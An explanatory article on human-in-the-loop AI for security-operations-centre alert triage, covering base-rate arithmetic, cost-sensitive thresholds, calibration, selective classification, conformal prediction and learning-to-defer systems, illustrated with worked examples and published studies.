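# Human-in-the-loop AI in cybersecurity: assisting analysts and using model confidence to direct their attention

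## How security alerts reach analysts and why most are false alarms

Human-in-the-loop AI in cybersecurity is software that helps find and judge signs of attack while leaving part of the decision to a person. That person is usually an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates possible attacks. Detection tools send the team alerts about activity that may be an attack, and there are far more alerts than the team can examine. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the volume of alerts, a shortage of skilled analysts and badly integrated tools as the reasons to bring AI into the work. AI can assist the analyst or decide in the analyst's place, and some teams already use it for both. How much to let AI decide depends a good deal on arithmetic that predates modern AI.

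### One alert, from the log to the analyst

A payroll clerk signs in to a company account from London at 9:00. At 9:50 somebody signs in to the same account from Madrid with the right password. The two cities are about 1,260 kilometres apart, so one person would have had to travel at about 1,500 kilometres an hour. Microsoft Entra ID, the service that checks the passwords, logs both sign-ins. Its log and those of many other systems go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which is in effect a search engine for logs that also runs detection rules over them.

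Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes a detection rule for this pattern called *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*. Every 30 minutes, the rule searches the previous 90 minutes for successful sign-ins by the same user from different regions, at least 500 kilometres apart, at an implied speed of at least 800 kilometres an hour. The clerk's account meets every condition, so an alert appears in the SOC's queue with a severity of "high" and a risk score of 73. Both values are set in the rule's definition and don't depend on anything about the clerk.

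A first-line analyst picks up the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three tiers of analysts: the first line does triage, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. Triage is the initial decision to close an alert or escalate it for fuller investigation.

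To decide, the analyst pulls up all the clerk's sign-ins around the time of the alert and compares their network addresses, network owners, browsers and operating systems. If the Madrid session came through the company's own VPN (a relay that makes traffic appear to start somewhere else) on the clerk's usual laptop, it was probably the clerk. A rented server and an unfamiliar browser suggest someone else, since payroll clerks rarely connect through a hosting company. The analyst also checks which applications the Madrid session opened and whether anyone has just registered a new phone or authenticator app on the account. Elastic also recommends asking the user.

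A sudden change in a user's apparent location can have many innocent explanations. Some mobile carriers route their customers through hubs in other countries, and some employees work on cloud desktops in distant data centres. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes another case, in which a traveller's phone in airplane mode can still appear connected to the office network, so the user seems to jump to the destination when the phone reconnects. Microsoft tells analysts to dismiss the alert in such cases, but to suspend the account, mark it as compromised and reset the password if the location really is unlikely for the user.

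Much of the evidence needed to judge the alert therefore lies outside it, and some, such as whether the clerk is on holiday in Spain, may not be in any log. The rule uses location as a proxy for identity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how SOCs write rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules which detect attacks through a proxy create significantly more work for analysts, as do rules that fail to separate successful malicious actions from unsuccessful ones. Rules that match a general characteristic also add work, though practitioners believe they catch more attacks. Better rules reduced the workload at a SOC without loss of coverage, so AI is not the only remedy, and it makes sense to ask of any AI triage tool whether a simpler fix to the rule would do the same job.

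### Counting the errors

If the clerk was using a VPN, the alert was a false alarm, meaning that harmless activity triggered it. If a thief was in the account and the analyst closed the alert as another VPN login, the result is a missed attack, which is real malicious activity that a tool or a person judged harmless. An attack is also missed if the thief logs in through a rented server in London, because the rule doesn't fire and the analyst has no alert to triage.

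Suppose the rule raises 200 alerts in a month. Four are from stolen accounts, and the rule misses a fifth thief, who signs in from London. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are attacks, is 4 in 200, or 2%. Recall, the share of attacks that the rule flags, is 4 in 5, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, and it depends on what counts as a case. If the company has 500,000 sign-ins that month, the base rate among sign-ins is 5 in 500,000, or 1 in 100,000. The base rate among alerts, which is the one the analyst faces, is 1 in 50, the same as the rule's precision. People who quote "the base rate" of attacks often don't say which one they mean.

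A confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely its verdict on an alert is to be right. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 in 100 verdicts at 90% confidence should be correct. Elastic's 73 is not a confidence score, so it does not mean there is a 73% chance that the clerk has lost a password.

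A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack can do almost any amount of damage to the organisation. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that a tool which suppresses alerts should remove as many as possible while keeping missed attacks within a small, fixed limit, and that overall accuracy should not be a goal.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why, starting with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick.

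For intrusions, write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is recall, and P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Axelsson applied the formula to a small hypothetical installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. In this example, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. If a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it produces about three alarms a day, and about 66% of its alarms are real. If its recall drops to 70%, that share falls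 to 58%. But if its false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000 instead, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

These inputs were assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged, and so was the choice of ten records as the unit. A different unit would change the base rate, and therefore the false-alarm rate a detector has to reach, but the general argument holds for any reasonable choice.

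The same arithmetic applies one step later, to a classifier that sorts the alerts detection rules have already raised. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack, and the classifier correctly labels 99% of attacks and 99% of false alarms. It will almost certainly flag the attack, but it will also flag 1% of the other 9,999 alerts, or about 100. The chance that a flagged alert is real is 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%. For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

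The classifier is very poor at identifying attacks, since 99 of every 100 alerts it flags are false alarms, but it is rather good at shortening the queue, because the analyst reads about 101 alerts instead of 10,000. The problem is the other 9,900 or so alerts a day, which nobody reads. Each has roughly a one in a million chance of being an attack, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of the tool's closures are correct. Yet the classifier still misses 1% of attacks, so a team that faces one attack a day would miss three or four a year. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and never catch an attack.

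High precision is still possible. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined the weak signals in a large volume of alerts at an enterprise with more than 50,000 employees, and their model detected all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. Axelsson's formula allows such a result if the false-alarm rate is low enough, and combining signals is a plausible way to lower it. For example, a sign-in from Madrid is weak evidence on its own, but much stronger if it comes through a rented server and is followed within minutes by a new authenticator app. However, this result comes from a single company, and teams with other tools and attackers may get different results.

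### What one SOC's alerts turned out to be

Organisations rarely let outsiders count their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person SOC monitors thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The study compares about 115 million network alerts collected from 2018 to 2022 with the SOC's own forensic reports on successful attacks. It also sorts the alerts from the 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022 by cause.

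| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

A benign trigger is an alert that fires correctly on activity for which the organisation has a good explanation. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from a false positive in the narrow sense, where the tool has made a mistake. The difference matters little to an analyst with a queue to clear, and both count as false alarms here because harmless activity raised them. Failed attempts are harder to classify because they come from real attackers, but they are overwhelmingly automated network scans, and there is usually nothing to investigate. Together with benign triggers, they make up 76% of the alerts. The remaining 24% may include undetected attacks, so the 0.01% includes only the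 attacks that the SOC knows about.

Even a detector that was better at recognising attacks could not rule out the benign triggers without knowledge of the organisation. About 2.7 million came from security testers whom the centre had engaged itself, and about 2.6 million came from failures of the logging system. Another 1.4 million or so concerned outside domain names on internal addresses, which are a sign of compromise elsewhere but normal at a centre that hosts joint projects. The organisation had not always written such knowledge down. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had never documented.

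The figure of 0.01% supports the base rate in the worked example, where one alert in 10,000 was real, but it counts alerts, and attacks were much rarer. The 1,114 alerts behind it came from three attacks. A break-in through a badly configured database in November 2021 produced 1,101 of them, and the other two attacks produced 12 and 1. Over the whole period, the centre suffered about one successful attack for every 4.8 million alerts, or one every six months or so. Without the database break-in, only about one alert in 1.1 million belonged to a successful attack.

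The measurement also does not confirm Axelsson's own number, because the two rates apply to different stages. Axelsson's two intrusions in 100,000 are a share of raw events, while the 0.01% is a share of the events that detection rules have already flagged as suspicious. Ndichu and colleagues correctly call the measurement consistent with Axelsson's constraint, since real attacks are a tiny minority at both stages. But it is a coincidence that the two rates are within a factor of four of each other.

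Alerts also miss some successful attacks. Over the full four years, Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the network alerts, which had led the SOC to seven of them. The SOC learned of the other four from the account's owner or another source. Most of those four began with a stolen account and went on to something quiet, such as copying a few files. A triage tool cannot help with attacks like these because it receives no useful alert about them. All these figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual machines, so a bank's figures could be quite different.

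### Ways to divide the work

A tool can do a little or a lot of the work on the clerk's alert. It might only gather evidence, such as the sign-in history and the owner of the Madrid address, so the analyst does not have to search for it. It might rank the queue, putting the clerk's alert ahead of a routine scan. Or it might recommend a verdict, such as "probably a VPN, close", for the analyst to approve. A person still formally decides in each case, but if nobody has time to finish a ranked queue, the alerts at the bottom are effectively closed without review.

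In automatic closure, the tool closes an alert on its own verdict and no human reviews it. Automatic containment acts on the systems themselves, blocking an account, a device or a connection without prior human approval. A clerk whose account is wrongly suspended will call the help desk within minutes, but the team may not learn of a wrongly closed alert until the damage shows. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, set out five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, and match the level to the complexity and risk of the task, so on their account a single setting for a whole SOC would make little sense.

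The supercomputing centre shows why a team might want some containment without waiting for a person. During the database break-in, the attacker got in at 3:42 in the morning and the first alert arrived two minutes later, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack and cut off the server until 7:11. In those three and a half hours, the attacker used the server to scan and guess passwords on outside machines. An automatic blocker stopped the attacker's scans of the centre's internal machines. Over the 578 days, that blocker handled 44.9% of all alerts with no human involvement. About two in five of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, according to Yang and colleagues' figures. Blocking a hired tester's scanner presumably does little harm, though, and the team would have been worse off without the blocker. Even with it, about 13,800 alerts a day remained, which would take about 230 hours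 to read at one minute each.

A framework from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, provides terms for this kind of mixture. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 paper that CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* calls a vision paper. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) defines the framework's three modes and tests them. In the automated mode, the AI decides alone. In the augmented mode, it hands the decision to an analyst and may supply context or a recommendation. In the collaborative mode, used when the analyst cannot settle the case either, the analyst and the AI search for further evidence together until the analyst is satisfied.

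A separate model, the rejector, moves alerts from one mode to another. Before a case reaches the classifier, the rejector scores how closely it resembles the classifier's training data. Cases above a cut-off go to the classifier, and the rest go to a person, a step known as deferral. The clerk's alert could take any of the three routes. If the Madrid address belongs to a known company VPN, the system closes the alert. If the network is unfamiliar, the analyst gets the alert with the sign-in history attached. If the history is ambiguous (right laptop, wrong browser, a new application with access to the mailbox), the analyst and the AI examine the logs together. One SOC can use all three modes on the same morning, even for alerts from the same rule.

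There is still little evidence that this improves decisions. Tariq and colleagues tested the modes on KDDCup99, an old public set of network-intrusion data, with simulated experts in place of analysts. Full automation scored 33.43%, deferral to the simulated expert 35.18%, and collaboration up to 96.24%. The small gain from deferral illustrates that passing on a hard case helps only if the recipient is more likely than the model to get it right. The large gain from collaboration depends on how the simulation models the expert and the helper, so it is weak evidence of how tired analysts would perform. Because the rejector measures familiarity, it could also miss an attacker who has stolen a password and is trying to look like the usual user.

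It remains unclear which decisions need a person. Some alerts are safe to close unread, some attacks move faster than any analyst, and some verdicts depend on facts that only a colleague knows. It is also unclear whether a model's confidence can identify the decisions that need a person, so that the few hundred alerts a team can read in a day are those where an analyst's review changes the outcome.

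## How a confidence score can decide what a person looks at

A team that can read only a few hundred of 10,000 alerts can choose them using a number the model already produces. The most useful number for triage is p, the model's estimate of the chance that an alert is a real attack. A confidence score is slightly different, because it estimates the chance that the model's verdict is correct. If p is 10%, the verdict is "harmless" and the confidence is 90%. A team that confuses the two could skip that alert, even though a 10% chance of an attack may well be high enough that somebody should read it.

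### What each mistake costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for a decision like this one: take the action with the lower expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, where an analyst investigates a harmless alert, and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. Correct decisions cost nothing for now. Closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, because it does harm only if the alert is real. Escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is cheaper when

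(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the review threshold t* is 1/11, so any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack deserves review. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses this ratio. The usual cut-off of 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

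Correct decisions are treated as free, although an analyst spends time on real attacks too. Elkan accounts for that time by measuring every cost from the same baseline. Suppose a review costs r whatever it finds, and an unread attack does harm L. A false alarm then costs r more than closing the alert, and a missed attack costs L − r more than reviewing it, so the threshold simplifies to r / L.

A missed attack probably costs a SOC far more than ten times as much as a review. At ten to one, the threshold is 9%, and analysts would read none of the alerts that the classifier flagged in the base-rate example, because each had only about a 1% chance of being real. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million for an average data breach. If a review costs $10 and every missed attack leads to a breach of that size, the threshold is about 1 in 488,000. An ordinary alert, with a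 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, is then worth reading, but the 9,900 that the classifier dismissed, at about one in a million each, still are not. Most missed attacks presumably do less damage than that, so the right threshold lies somewhere in the wide range between these two. A team has to choose a threshold before it can use scores to decide which alerts to close.

With a threshold of 9%, the closest decisions are about alerts with a probability near 9%, not near 50%. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates "high uncertainty" alerts even if they fall below the threshold. But they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, which is always above 9%, so the rule can never change a decision.

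### Making the scores mean what they say

Comparing p with t* makes sense only if p is accurate, which is where calibration comes in. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's verdict, Y is the truth and P̂ is the model's confidence. (In this formula, p stands for a level of confidence in the verdict.) Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of cases, so the standard measure sorts verdicts into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

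ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and n is the total. Say 800 verdicts average 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, while another 200 average 70% confidence and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06.

The ECE can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 verdicts at 99% confidence, of which 9,900 are "harmless" and all correct, and 100 are "attack" and all wrong. The ECE is zero because 99% of the verdicts are right, yet every attack the model reports is a false alarm. For triage, it is better to apply the definition to the probability of attack, p, so that 10% of the alerts with a p of 10% should be real. Even then, the ECE in this example is about 2%, because only 100 of the 10,000 scores are far off. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst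 bin, which is 99 percentage points here.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) reports that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one on a set of images, but also far too confident. A likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

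There are several ways to repair the scores without retraining the model, and all of them need held-out cases with known answers. They start from the logit z, which is the logarithm of the odds: if p is 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and z is about 4.6. Platt scaling stretches and shifts the logit before turning it back into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The values of a and b are chosen to best fit the held-out cases. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. It can fit any rising curve but needs more data to do so reliably. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. With T = 2, a score of 99% becomes about 91%, while 50% stays at 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that when there are only two classes, this is Platt scaling with b set to zero. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling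 worked surprisingly well on most of their image and text datasets.

The hard part for a SOC is getting enough held-out cases. If analysts audit 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Checking a threshold of 1 in 488,000 the same way would take about 1.5 million audits with no attacks found. When breaches are expensive, closing alerts unread is justified only at very low probabilities of attack, which anyone is unlikely to verify.

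### When attacks are rarer than in the training data

These repairs all assume that the held-out cases resemble those the model will be used on. In security they often don't, because attacks are rare and may make up a far larger share of the training set than of the live queue. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect the class proportions in its training data, unless training weights the classes differently.

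Elkan worked out how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, and the calculation is easiest in odds. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alert is an attack are the odds before looking at it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Writing b for the old base rate, b′ for the new one and p′ for the corrected probability:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − b) / b] × [b′ / (1 − b′)]

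Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on data where half the cases are malicious, and it gives an alert a score of 0.99. The odds that the alert is malicious are 99 to 1, and because the base rate was even, these odds come entirely from the evidence. In a queue where one alert in 10,000 is malicious, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The same evidence raises them to 99 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.98%. This is Axelsson's argument applied to a single score. To pass the 9% threshold in that queue, an alert would need a score of about 0.999 on the half-malicious data.

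The correction adds the same constant to every logit, about −9.2 in this example. Platt scaling can learn that constant as b if the team refits it on recent alerts. Temperature scaling has no b, so refitting it can't add the constant. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not by themselves handle a base rate that changes after the fit.

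Elkan's formula holds only if attacks become rarer or more common while attacks and harmless cases each look the same as before, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls prior shift. That is a strong assumption for a SOC. If a company moves its staff to a new VPN, harmless sign-ins start to look more like sign-ins from stolen accounts, and the formula cannot correct for that. The base rate can also jump within a day. At the supercomputing centre, nearly all the alerts from successful attacks came from one break-in, so the average rate was too low during the break-in and too high for most of the time around it.

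### Two scorers and fifty reviews

A score can also be well calibrated but rank alerts poorly, or the reverse. Suppose a SOC has 1,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks, and its analysts have time to review 50.

Scorer A gives every alert a 1% chance of being an attack. Since 10 of the 1,000 alerts are attacks, A is perfectly calibrated. But its identical scores give a team no basis for choosing which alerts to read, so 50 reviews will find 0.5 attacks on average. Scorer B gives 90% to 50 alerts, 8 of which are attacks, and 40% to the other 950, which contain the remaining 2. B's probabilities are much too high, and its ECE, measured on the probability of attack, is about 0.41, compared with zero for A. Yet a team that reviews B's top 50 alerts finds 8 of the 10 attacks.

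If the only job is to fill 50 slots, B is the better tool and its numbers don't matter. They start to matter when a tool uses them to close alerts. With a missed attack costing ten times as much as a false alarm, the 9% threshold gives these results:

| Score | Alerts reviewed | Attacks found | Attacks missed | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| B, before calibration | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
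| B, after calibration | 50 | 8 | 2 | 62 |

Before calibration, both of B's scores are above the 9% threshold, so the tool escalates every alert and doesn't reduce the team's work. After calibration, the 90% becomes 16% (8 in 50) and the 40% becomes about 0.2% (2 in 950), so the threshold falls between them. Platt scaling or isotonic regression could make this change, but temperature scaling could not, because it can't move a score from above 50% to below it. Applying Elkan's correction on the assumption that B's scores were right for half-malicious data wouldn't help either. It would turn the 90% into about 8%, just below the threshold, and the tool would close every alert, including all 10 attacks.

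The result also depends on the costs. If a missed attack costs more than 474 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops below 0.2%, and even the calibrated B doesn't justify closing any alerts. Analysts can still use its ranking to decide where to start. Probabilities that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. If B had given the bottom 950 alerts a probability of 0.01%, the team would have expected to miss about 0.1 attacks by closing them, but would have missed two.

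In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers at three machine-learning venues and found that most relied on measures with a fixed threshold or a fixed number of top cases. They argue for evaluating probabilities across a range of thresholds and base rates instead. If analysts can read exactly 50 alerts in a shift, the number of attacks among the 50 highest-scored alerts seems a good measure. The criticism is stronger when alerts are closed automatically, because the right threshold is uncertain and the base rate changes.

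### Letting the model decline a case

A tool can decide the easy alerts and pass the rest to a person. The classic version is Chow's reject rule, which *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) traces to work by Chow in 1970. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and handing the case to a person carries a penalty of d, the model should decide the case only when its chance of being wrong is below d. With d = 0.1, a person gets every case where the model is less than 90% confident.

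This treats both kinds of error alike, which is unsuitable for security, but the same reasoning works with unequal costs. Suppose a review costs 1, a missed attack costs 100 and wrongly blocking an employee's account costs 20. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing the alert costs 100 × p on average, so it beats a review when p is below 1%. Automatic containment costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, so it beats a review when p is above 95%. An analyst reviews everything in between. The calculation assumes that the analyst is always right and that containment stops a real attack completely, so the true boundaries would be different, but it shows why a SOC might sensibly close some alerts, contain others and still need analysts for the rest.

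A risk–coverage curve plots a tool's error rate on the cases it decides alone (selective risk) against the share of all cases it decides alone (coverage). If a tool closes the bottom 950 of Scorer B's alerts, coverage is 95% and two of the closed alerts are attacks, a risk of about 0.2%. Scorer A doesn't rank the alerts, so closing any 950 of them would miss 9.5 attacks on average, a risk of 1%. With a perfect ranking, the tool could close 990 alerts without missing an attack.

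In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure the distance between a tool's curve and the perfect one as a gap in accuracy at each level of coverage. They show that several sources of error set an upper limit on this gap: cases that are ambiguous whatever the model does, a model too weak for the task, cases ranked in the wrong order, too little test data, and practical problems such as drift. The ranking error is the accuracy the model loses by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the model's accuracy on the best possible selection of cases minus its accuracy on the selection of the same size that it actually accepts.

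Calibration does little to fix ranking error. A method that only stretches or shifts the scores leaves the cases in the same order, so the tool accepts the same ones at any given coverage. Isotonic regression can create ties, but it never swaps two alerts. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are many classes, but not when the only two are "attack" and "harmless". In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while averaging five independently trained networks narrowed it the most. Improving the order requires new information about each case, such as disagreement between models. For the clerk's sign-in, that information might come from a log that the first model never used.

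They also describe a test in which a SOC could use its own labelled alerts to train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the order in which analysts review alerts has room for improvement.

The gap widened when the test data differed from the training data, for instance when tissue images came from another hospital. This matters for a SOC because its data changes constantly. The theory also counts all errors equally, so when attacks are rare, a tool that labels everything harmless stays very close to the perfect curve. A curve for triage should instead count missed attacks or weight errors by their consequences.

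### A guarantee from past attacks

Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the average share of attacks a tool misses, even if its model is poor. For example, the model scores 99 past attacks that were not used to build it, based on how much each looks like an attack. If these and a new attack are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 was equally likely, the new one has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring below all the others. A tool that closes only the alerts scoring below all 99 will therefore miss no more than 1% of attacks on average.

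In the general method, the user picks an acceptable error rate, and the tool gives each case a set of labels that omits the true one no more often than that rate. An alert labelled both "harmless" and "attack" is a natural one to send to an analyst. But a guarantee across all alerts is nearly useless when attacks are rare, because a tool can meet it by calling everything harmless. The guarantee has to cover attacks separately, as in the example, which requires enough past attacks, and the supercomputing centre had only 11 to study in four years.

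Exchangeability is also hard to satisfy. Attackers change their methods, partly in response to what defenders catch, and a thousand alerts from the same break-in are closer to one example than to a thousand. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each type of attack separately, so a tool could stay within its 1% limit on missed attacks and still miss every attack that uses a stolen password. Nor does the guarantee limit the analysts' workload. If the score is poor at separating attacks from harmless alerts, hardly any alerts will score below all 99 attacks, and the analysts will have to read almost everything.

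Some malware detectors already use parts of the method. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes one called Transcendent, which checks how well each new file fits labelled examples of its predicted class and gives no verdict on files that fit badly. Transcendent sets its cut-offs to perform well on past data, so it seems to use the conformal scores without keeping the simple guarantee.

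### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule takes no account of how good the person is. Learning to defer does, by training a model on the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) writes the quantity to minimise as

Loss = [model decides] × (model's loss) + [person decides] × (person's loss)

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't.

The team collects past alerts with their true outcomes and the analysts' verdicts. It then trains a classifier to classify alerts and a rejector to choose between the classifier and the analyst. It can train the two in turn or together. Joint training allows the classifier to be less accurate on alerts that analysts handle well so that it can be more accurate on the others. For each new alert, the rejector estimates whether the classifier or the analyst has the lower expected loss and routes the alert accordingly.

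A cut-off on model confidence can send analysts the wrong alerts because it ignores how likely they are to be right. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one alert, but analysts get that type right only 55% of the time. On another alert, the model has a 90% chance of being right, but an analyst who knows about this week's security test has a 99% chance. A 75% cut-off would send the first alert to an analyst and leave the second to the model, when the reverse would be more accurate.

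The drawback is that most methods need a verdict from every team member on every training case, according to *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a fraud-detection dataset for this kind of research. No SOC has that data, because normally one person closes an alert and the others never see it. A system that learns on the job also gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, a limit that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds into its model. If the system wrongly closes alerts about a certain kind of attack, no analyst corrects it, and it may go on closing them with full confidence. A team can reduce this risk by having analysts review a random sample of closed alerts, although the sample would have to be large to catch rare mistakes.

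### The SOC version

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a learning-to-defer system for prioritising security alerts and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. The system, L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), sorts alerts into five priorities: critical, high, medium, low and normal (harmless).

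A group of classifiers first assigns a priority to each alert. The system then searches the alerts an analyst has already checked and, if it finds a match, copies that alert's priority. For each remaining alert, a second model decides whether to accept the classifiers' priority or ask an analyst, based on that priority and on how closely the alert resembles the checked alerts at each priority level. The system stores the analyst's answer, and the second model learns from it through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

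The model earns 9 points for passing on a critical alert that had the wrong priority, and 7, 5, 3 or 1 for a high, medium, low or normal (harmless) one. It loses 5 points for passing on an alert whose priority was already right, and scores 0 when it doesn't pass an alert on. These rewards work like the cost threshold: leaving aside later rewards, passing on an alert has a positive expected reward when the chance of an error is above 5 / (5 + 9), or 36%, for a critical alert, and above 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%, for a normal one. A 36% threshold is high for critical alerts, given the damage a missed attack can do. Jalalvand and colleagues did not tune these values, and say that users can adjust them.

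Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public sets of recorded network traffic with labelled attacks. The simulation lasted 12 weeks, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who could spend 48 minutes of each hour on them. A review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The datasets' labels stood in for the analyst's answers, so the simulated analyst was always correct. They compared L2DHF with the classifiers alone and with a simpler system that sent an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

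On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF gave 197 critical alerts the wrong priority, compared with 1,154 for the simpler system and 1,344 for the classifiers alone. It also learned to pass fewer alerts to analysts, from an average of 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. But telling harmless alerts from real ones is most of the work in a SOC, and on this dataset the classifiers had already recognised all of the roughly 717,000 harmless alerts unaided, so L2DHF could skip them.

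CICIDS2017 was harder. L2DHF reached 100% accuracy on critical alerts, but only on the 348 of 553 it had time to process. The other 205 kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right about 62% of the time. Weighting the published figures by the number of alerts puts L2DHF at roughly 86% on all critical alerts, compared with 62% for the classifiers alone. On all alerts above "normal", L2DHF reaches about 85%, compared with 79% for the simpler system and 77% for the classifiers. L2DHF therefore improves on both, but by much less than the 100% figure implies.

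Some of L2DHF's advantage over the simpler system may come from sorting alerts by predicted severity rather than from learning to defer. L2DHF sorted the alerts before using the analyst's time, while the simpler system processed a similar share of alerts at every severity level and used up much of the analyst's hour on harmless ones. Sorting the queue is easy to do without reinforcement learning. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing tools of this kind against a ranking by severity alone, with as many reviews as the team can do in a day, but L2DHF's comparison did not include such a ranking.

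The simulated queues also contained a much higher proportion of attacks than a real queue probably would. About 11% of the UNSW-NB15 alerts and 19% of the CICIDS2017 alerts were above "normal", while successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of alerts at the supercomputing centre. The simulations assumed a perfect analyst, but Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make errors, and that the system would keep a wrong answer in its store and copy it to every matching alert.

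### Staff time as a limit

The threshold t* depends only on costs, so it can easily send a team more alerts than the team can read. In the L2DHF simulation, the analyst had time for between 10 and 48 of the 400 alerts that arrived each hour. When more alerts pass the threshold than the team can handle, the real cut-off is the score of the last alert somebody gets to, and the order of the queue determines which attacks people see.

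Alerts take different amounts of time to check, so sorting them by probability alone isn't always best. Checking an alert that has a 10% chance of being an attack and takes 4.5 minutes to review finds, on average, about 0.022 attacks per minute. Checking one that has a 4% chance and takes one minute finds 0.04. If both attacks would do the same harm, the analyst should start with the second alert.

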